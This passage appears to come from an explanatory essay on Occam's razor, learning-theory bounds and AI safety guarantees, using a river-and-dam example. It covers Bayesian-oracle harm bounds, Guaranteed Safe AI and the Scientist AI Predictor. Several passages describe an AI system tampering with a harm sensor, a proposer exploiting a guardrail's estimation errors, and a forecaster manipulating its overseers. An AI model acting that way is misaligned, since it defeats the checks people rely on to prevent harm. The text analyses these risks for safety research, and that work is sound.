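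Forster and Sober themselves raised the objection that someone could look at the data and define a family containing only one curve, which passes through every point. That family has no adjustable parameters, so its penalty is zero. Sterkenburg replies that such guarantees apply only to families chosen before seeing the data.

Another objection is that the argument has limited scope. Sterkenburg describes a consensus among philosophers that Akaike's method cannot explain, for example, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the records, so it does not apply to the dam. Even on ordinary days, it is an approximation for large n, and it assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption because many of their settings give the same predictions.

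### Does Solomonoff's prior justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff's universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and its forecasts converge to the true probabilities for every computable process. This seems to be a better argument for trusting simplicity, but convergence does not by itself show that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the convergence of Solomonoff's forecasts does not justify Occam's razor. Convergence requires only that the true process have some positive weight. Forecasts also converge under a prior that gives a particular million-bit program more weight than a ten-bit one, provided the prior gives every program some positive weight. Mixtures with any computable positive weights form the same class as Solomonoff's priors for different programming languages. Convergence depends on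 the assumption that some program generates the data, which is an assumption about computability rather than simplicity.

The weights do affect how much the forecaster can lose, since its total expected excess loss is at most ln(1/w) if the true process has weight w. Favoring short programs therefore helps if the true process has a short program in the chosen language, but the argument was supposed to establish that it does.

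Some researchers defend the universal prior as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that this gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of language and limits on computing. He also cites Sven Neth's argument that two defenses of universal priors conflict. Defenders say that the choice of language does not matter because different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and that the priors' uncomputability does not matter because programs can approximate them. But the approximations need not converge, so relying on them undermines the first defense.

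### Four measures of complexity

So far, complexity has sometimes meant the number of parameters and sometimes the length of a description, and these can differ greatly. The rule "answer yes when sin(ax) is positive" has one adjustable parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite because there are sets of inputs of every size for which each pattern of answers can be produced by some value of a. Conversely, requential codes can describe a trained language model in about one bit per parameter. Description length leads directly to the Occam bound, which a parameter count does not, but description length depends on the code.

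In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, parameters count only through their effects on predictions. For small ε, the volume of parameter settings whose excess loss is below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. If each of k parameters has its own effect, each must be within about √ε of its best value, so λ is k/2. But if the predictions depend only on the product of two parameters, and the best value of that product is zero, either parameter can take any value as long as the other is zero, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

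If the family contains the true distribution, a Bayesian average over its models has an expected excess loss of about λ/n on the next case. For the river model with 1,000 independent parameters and 100,000 records, λ is 500 and the expected excess loss is about 0.005 nats. If many parameters were redundant and λ were 50, it would be about 0.0005 nats.

Rewriting the parameters in a different smooth form does not change λ, so this measure avoids part of the language problem. But λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows, so for trained networks researchers estimate it from how the loss changes near the trained settings. A parameter that affects predictions only when the dam is open also has no effect on the loss and adds nothing to λ, so a model with a very small λ could still predict anything about an opening.

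Finzi and colleagues (2026) introduced epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) defines it using two-part codes. Epiplexity is the length of the program that, among those that run within a time limit, minimizes the total description length of program and data. The rest of the description, which looks random to this observer, is the time-bounded entropy.

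For example, a good pseudorandom generator can turn a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A short program and the seed describe the whole sequence, but an observer without the seed has no practical way to find that description. For this observer, the best description is "fair coin tosses" followed by the million bits, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits.

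The earlier example of two-part codes compared river models of 1,000 and 16,000 bits. If those were the only programs the authority could run, the epiplexity of its 100,000 records would be 1,000 bits. With 300,000 records it would be 16,000 bits, because the longer model would give the shorter total code length.

| Measure | Value in the river example | What the value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1,000 | How someone writes the family of models |
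| Code length | 16,000 bits | The code |
| Learning coefficient | 500 or less | The family and the true distribution |
| Epiplexity | 1,000 bits | The data and the observer's computing limit |

Unlike someone applying Occam's razor, Finzi and colleagues favor more complexity, and suggest training on data with high epiplexity. They reason that a model that has learned more structure may be able to reuse it on tasks unlike its training data. This is one of the few arguments linking complexity to performance outside the data. But they note that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. For example, a model trained on gauge records could learn a lot about storms but nothing about dams.

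### Flexible models that prefer simple solutions

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that large neural networks are consistent with Occam's razor, even though they predict well with enormous numbers of parameters. Designers can give a very flexible model a "soft inductive bias", a mild preference for simpler solutions among those that fit the data, instead of restricting it to simple solutions. For example, a river model might allow every gauge to affect every other but start from a prior in which most of these effects are close to zero. The model then uses a complicated solution only when simpler ones don't fit the records well.

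Wilson says this explains several results that many people consider peculiar to deep learning, such as the ability of networks to fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. Other kinds of models show the same behavior, and PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds can describe it. These bounds depend on the prior weight of the chosen solution, so adding parameters doesn't necessarily loosen them.

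Sterkenburg discusses some direct evidence that networks have a preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave small networks random parameters and recorded which yes-or-no functions they computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this would help explain why networks predict well, if real data are simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg considers the finding only a starting point, because researchers still have to work out which kinds of data the preference suits.

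In the dam example, a preference for simpler models could easily favor the wrong one. The rule that the two gauges rise together is shorter than one that calculates the flow past the dam, but it fails when the dam opens.

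## Can keeping many plausible models give a bound that one model cannot?

When river models disagree about the dam, the authority could keep them all instead of choosing one, and plan for the worst forecast. Suppose one model gives a 2% chance that opening the dam floods the town, and another gives 30%. If either model is correct, the true chance is at most 30%. This bound holds even if the authority doesn't know which model is correct and nobody has ever opened the dam.

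Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a set of models that all fit the data, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. The highest estimate of harm in the set is never lower than the correct model's estimate, however rare the event. A majority vote lacks this guarantee because the correct model may be in the minority. The hard part is deciding which models to keep, because a rule that drops poor models might also drop the correct one.

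### How far the true theory's weight can fall

As in the mixture bound, each theory is a distribution over whole histories, so the records can depend on one another. If the true theory P has prior weight w, its posterior weight after a history x is wP(x)/Q(x), where Q is the mixture of all the theories. Unrepresentative records can favor a false theory for a while and lower P's posterior weight.

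The ratio Q(x)/P(x) shows how far it can fall. The ratio starts at 1, and its expected value under P is the sum of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) over all histories that P allows, which is a sum of Q's probabilities and so is at most 1. The same argument works from any later day onward, so the ratio never grows on average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare such a quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, buying now and selling if it did would make a profit on average.

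Ville's inequality makes this precise. A nonnegative quantity that never grows on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

posterior weight of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior weight.

No better limit is possible in general. Suppose there are two theories, and the true one has a prior weight of 0.1. The true theory gives some event on the first day a probability of 1%, while the other gives it a probability of 100%. If the event happens, which has a 1% chance, the true theory's weight falls to 0.0011 and stays there because the two theories make identical predictions after that day. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.001.

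### The plausible set and the harm bound

To build the set of plausible theories, a program ranks all theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined weight never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior weight of α or more stays in the set. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

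true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives.

This holds for every query on every day at once, so an optimizer cannot find a plan whose danger the set underestimates, as it could with a single model. A theory that predicts well for years and then misleads people at a critical moment, even by design, can't make this rule miss a danger, but it can cause a false alarm that blocks a harmless action.

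The bound takes very improbable theories into account. If describing the true theory requires 20 bits, its prior weight is 2^(-20), or about one in a million. With δ = 0.01, α must be below about 10^(-8). The authority might then have to keep the dam closed because of a theory with a posterior probability of one in 100 million.

For independent records, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no α. With enough records, the true probability of harm is at most the probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. But nobody knows how many records are enough. The theories must also all give different distributions over the records, which rules out including two theories that differ only about the dam. The bound for dependent data doesn't have this requirement, so it allows both the model in which the sluice gate wets the meadow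 and the one in which rain does.

A set of plausible models can also include two theories of what "harm" means. Suppose a sensor records whether the town floods. One theory equates harm with a flood, and the other equates it with a flood that the sensor records. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If the first theory is true and counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the bound can stop an AI system's first attempt to tamper. Once tampering has occurred, the false records may remove the true theory from the set.

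### Complexity and the evidence needed to drop a false theory

Complexity enters the bound through the prior. Each extra bit in the true theory's description halves the largest safe α, so false theories stay in the set for longer. Suppose a false theory has the same prior weight as the true one, which by now has nearly all of the posterior weight. The false theory leaves the set once the records have favored the truth by

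L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) nats,

where L is the length of the true theory's description in bits. The same sum appears in the Occam bound. For 20 bits and δ = 0.01 it is 18.5 nats, and for 1,000 bits it is 698.

Suppose floodwater reaches the hospital in 10% of floods, and several false theories give higher figures but are right about everything else. The table shows the average number of floods needed to remove each false theory.

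| False theory's probability that a flood reaches the hospital | Floods needed if the truth takes 20 bits | Floods needed if the truth takes 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 610 |
| 0.4 | 82 | 3,100 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 19,000 |

The authority's records contain about 100 floods. Even in the 20-bit case, a theory that gives 36% would typically still be in the set, so the bound would be at least 36% although the true figure is 10%. Counting how often the water reached the hospital in those floods would give a limit of about 22%. This limit is tighter because it covers only one question, chosen in advance.

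A false theory that agrees with the truth on every recorded day never leaves the set. The bound for the dam is therefore at least as high as the probability of disaster under the worst theory that fits the records and has enough prior weight. If one such theory predicts disaster with certainty, the bound is 1. This is more useful than false confidence, but it gives the authority no information about the dam.

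The authority also doesn't know L, so it has to guess an upper limit on L before choosing α. If it guesses too low, the true theory may drop out of the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible features, which are randomly 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the average reward by 1, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The program has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible lists and gives them equal prior weights. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the machines with the highest average rewards are often the most dangerous.

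The experiment consisted of 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each. Before each turn, a guardrail blocks any machine whose estimated probability of exploding exceeds a limit C. If it blocks all ten, the game ends. One guardrail used the plausible set, one used the posterior-weighted average over all theories, and one used the true list, which the other two had no access to.

The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Values in between gave similar results to the weighted average. With C = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% risk per game.

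The guarantee applies only at small, cautious values of α. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so for δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.00001. With α that small, all 1,024 theories are in the set at the start, so the guardrail treats every machine as if all of its features raised the reward. It may block all ten machines before the program has learned anything. For larger values of α, the set's highest estimate was at or above the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this overall result came from the less dangerous machines. For machines with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

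This test gave the weighted average an advantage, because the program's prior exactly matched the way the researchers drew the hidden list, which nobody can arrange outside a simulation.

### The cost in caution and computation

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Even with unlimited data, some simple theories that fit the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. A human mentor who demonstrates safe behavior could help, since each demonstration is evidence against the theories that predicted harm from it. The authority could learn about the relief channel this way, but the mentor would have to open the dam, which means taking the risk the authority wants to assess.

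Computation is another obstacle. With an α of 10^(-8), the set can contain up to 100 million theories. A program that samples theories from the posterior would need about 100 million draws to expect to see a theory of weight 10^(-8) once, and that theory might be the one that predicts disaster. The program also has to find the most pessimistic theory for each new query.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. But the theorem covers only exact posteriors, and a trained network's estimates have errors. They ask how to make sure that the AI system proposing actions has not learned to exploit those errors, which would bring back the optimizer's curse.

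### When no theory on the list is true

The guarantee also fails if the true theory has no prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered give heads a probability of 60% and 40%. Each toss moves the log-odds between the theories up or down by 0.41 nats, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 100. The odds in favor of one theory are then more than 10^17 to 1, although both are equally wrong. If the favored theory is the one that gives 40%, the plausible set for α = 10^(-8) contains only that theory. If heads means harm, the bound on the probability of harm is then 40%, which is below the true probability of 50%.

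Adding a theory for the fair coin solves this case, but no list that a computer can handle contains an exact description of a river and the people who manage it. One response is to make each theory less specific. "The chance of heads is always between 40% and 60%" is true of the fair coin, and remains true if someone secretly swaps coins between tosses, as long as every coin's chance of heads is within that range.

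A theory of this kind corresponds to a credal set, a closed set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to the members, so researchers call the uncertainty within the set Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates credal sets with bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Suppose the chance of red is between 30% and 70%, and a ticket pays 100 if the ball is red. Someone who decides by the worst case pays at most 30 for the ticket.

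Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making built on such sets. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a learner with a list of these less specific models. They assume that at least one model on the list is true, meaning that the actual probabilities always stay within its sets. Within those sets, the environment may behave in any way, including working against the learner. Their example is a household robot that can describe moving objects with ordinary probabilities but people only with sets of them.

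A model's guarantee is the reward that its best action earns in the worst case. Appel and Kosoy bound how far the learner's total reward over T rounds can fall short of T times the guarantee of a true model. For two classes of problem, the bound grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall goes to zero as T grows. Several models can be true at once, and the learner then does nearly as well as the highest of their guarantees.

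*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this target, a true model's worst-case value, is easier to match than the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is the target in related work. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that learning to match the best action in hindsight can take exponentially long in some of these environments. Their algorithm for environments with changing states is too slow to be practical.

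Acting on the worst case also complicates learning, because an observation can reverse a sensible plan. Suppose two models both give a 50% chance of rain. If it stays dry, the authority earns 10 under model A and nothing under model B. If it rains, releasing water earns 4 under A and 6 under B, while storing it earns 5 under both. Before the weather is known, planning to release water if it rains has the better worst-case expected value, 3 compared with 2.5 for storing. Once it rains, if the authority considers only what can still happen, storing has the better worst case, 5 compared with 4. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the reversal by adding to each model's score the expected value, under that model, from the outcomes that did not occur.

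Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a program that updates in this way (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). In a small test environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case losses than standard learning programs. The program handles only decisions with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, so the test gives little evidence about rivers.

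A less specific theory is more likely to be true but gives a weaker bound. For example, the statement "The chance that opening the dam floods the town is between 0% and 100%" is certainly true, but it is useless because it rules out no probability.

### Guarantees that hold inside a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a world-model to certify AI systems. The world-model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world-model. The proof may limit the probability of a violation rather than rule violations out. For example, it might show that a program controlling the river's gates has at most a 1% chance of flooding the town within a year.

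They rank ways of obtaining a world-model on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator, such as the river model, is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires proofs that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world-model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Critics object that such a proof is about the model rather than the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules from which to derive strong guarantees, and that data on the starting conditions would be inadequate anyway. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land. In a talk, *Formal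 Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world-model matches reality closely enough.

Defenders of the framework accept that the guarantee is relative to a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can be imprecise as long as everything in it is true. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the exact temperature. The post suggests using sets of distributions for whatever the modelers cannot predict. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behavior this way, requiring the proof to hold for every behavior in a specified set.

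The main disagreement is over whether useful models of this kind exist for complicated systems. One commenter on the post dismisses the idea that anyone can build them. Another asks how to construct one for human psychology. A set that includes everything a person might do is easy to write down, but hardly any plan is safe against all of it. A narrower set makes more plans provably safe, but requires evidence that people will stay within it.

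Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world-models must then be possible. This argument seems weak, because a model can be accurate enough for a plan to succeed and still miss routes to harm that a safety guarantee must cover. Their reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world is stronger. A world-model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can check them.

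They also describe how the model's unreliability would weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step, a guarantee over T steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)^T. The argument about long outputs from language models uses the same formula. For this probability to be 99% over 1,000 steps, e must be about 0.00001. Neither accuracy nor description length gives such a bound for actions that the records do not cover.

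A monitor can check the model's assumptions while the system runs, and switch to a simpler and safer controller when observations depart from the model. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor tests that condition. The commenter who doubts that sound models are feasible disagrees, saying that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring works well for errors that show up before they do damage, but an error about the dam may not show up until the flood.

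### Honesty relative to the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, such as "it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The prior favors causal models with short descriptions, and the paper assumes that at least one of them is correct.

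The accuracy argument begins with a program that labels each record in the data as a direct observation, such as a measurement, or as a claim somebody made. If a newspaper reports that a river flooded, the record states that the newspaper said so. During training, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that the river did flood. One real flood can explain many separate reports, so a network that explains the data well should learn about floods and not only about what people write. The paper presents this as an assumption that researchers should test.

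The paper then assumes that with enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all queries of the kind that people ask. Unjustified confidence therefore becomes rare. For example, if the Predictor gives more than 95% to a statement to which the posterior gives less than 90%, its error is more than five percentage points, and errors that large become rare by assumption. This guarantee is again about typical queries, and the paper acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident about unusual ones.

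The safety argument addresses a different risk, that the Predictor might steer events through its answers. A flood forecast can change what the authority does, so a system rewarded for the results of its forecasts could learn to manipulate the authority. The training process therefore never rewards or selects a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail also withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

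Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper bounds the probability of this by

C × R.

Before training begins, some fraction of the Predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these fractions, and C is the most that training can multiply any of them by. The proof sums over the levels of loss, so the bound is useful only if C and R are small. Nobody can compute either directly.

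The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(-20,000). The paper says that this figure only conveys a sense of scale and that the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors often have a common cause. If a single misconception with a probability of 1% produced all 10,000 errors, the probability of all of them occurring would be 1%.

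Small risks might also add up. If the guardrail allows each answer to raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, then 100 answers could raise them by 10, enough to take the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2%. The paper therefore needs a separate assumption that the total risk stays acceptable when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly.

Most importantly for error bounds, *Safety from Honesty* measures danger under the posterior rather than the true distribution. More computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself gets closer to the truth only with more or better data. The paper says its theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes.

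Suppose two theories fit the authority's records. Under the first, which has 99.9% of the posterior weight, opening the dam is harmless. Under the second, which has 0.1%, opening it has an 80% chance of flooding the town. The posterior probability of a flood is then 0.08%, so a guardrail that permits risks of up to 0.1% would allow the opening. If the second theory is true, the Predictor's estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, even though it reports the posterior correctly. With an α of 0.001 or less, the plausible set would include the second theory, and the bound on the probability of a flood would be 80%.
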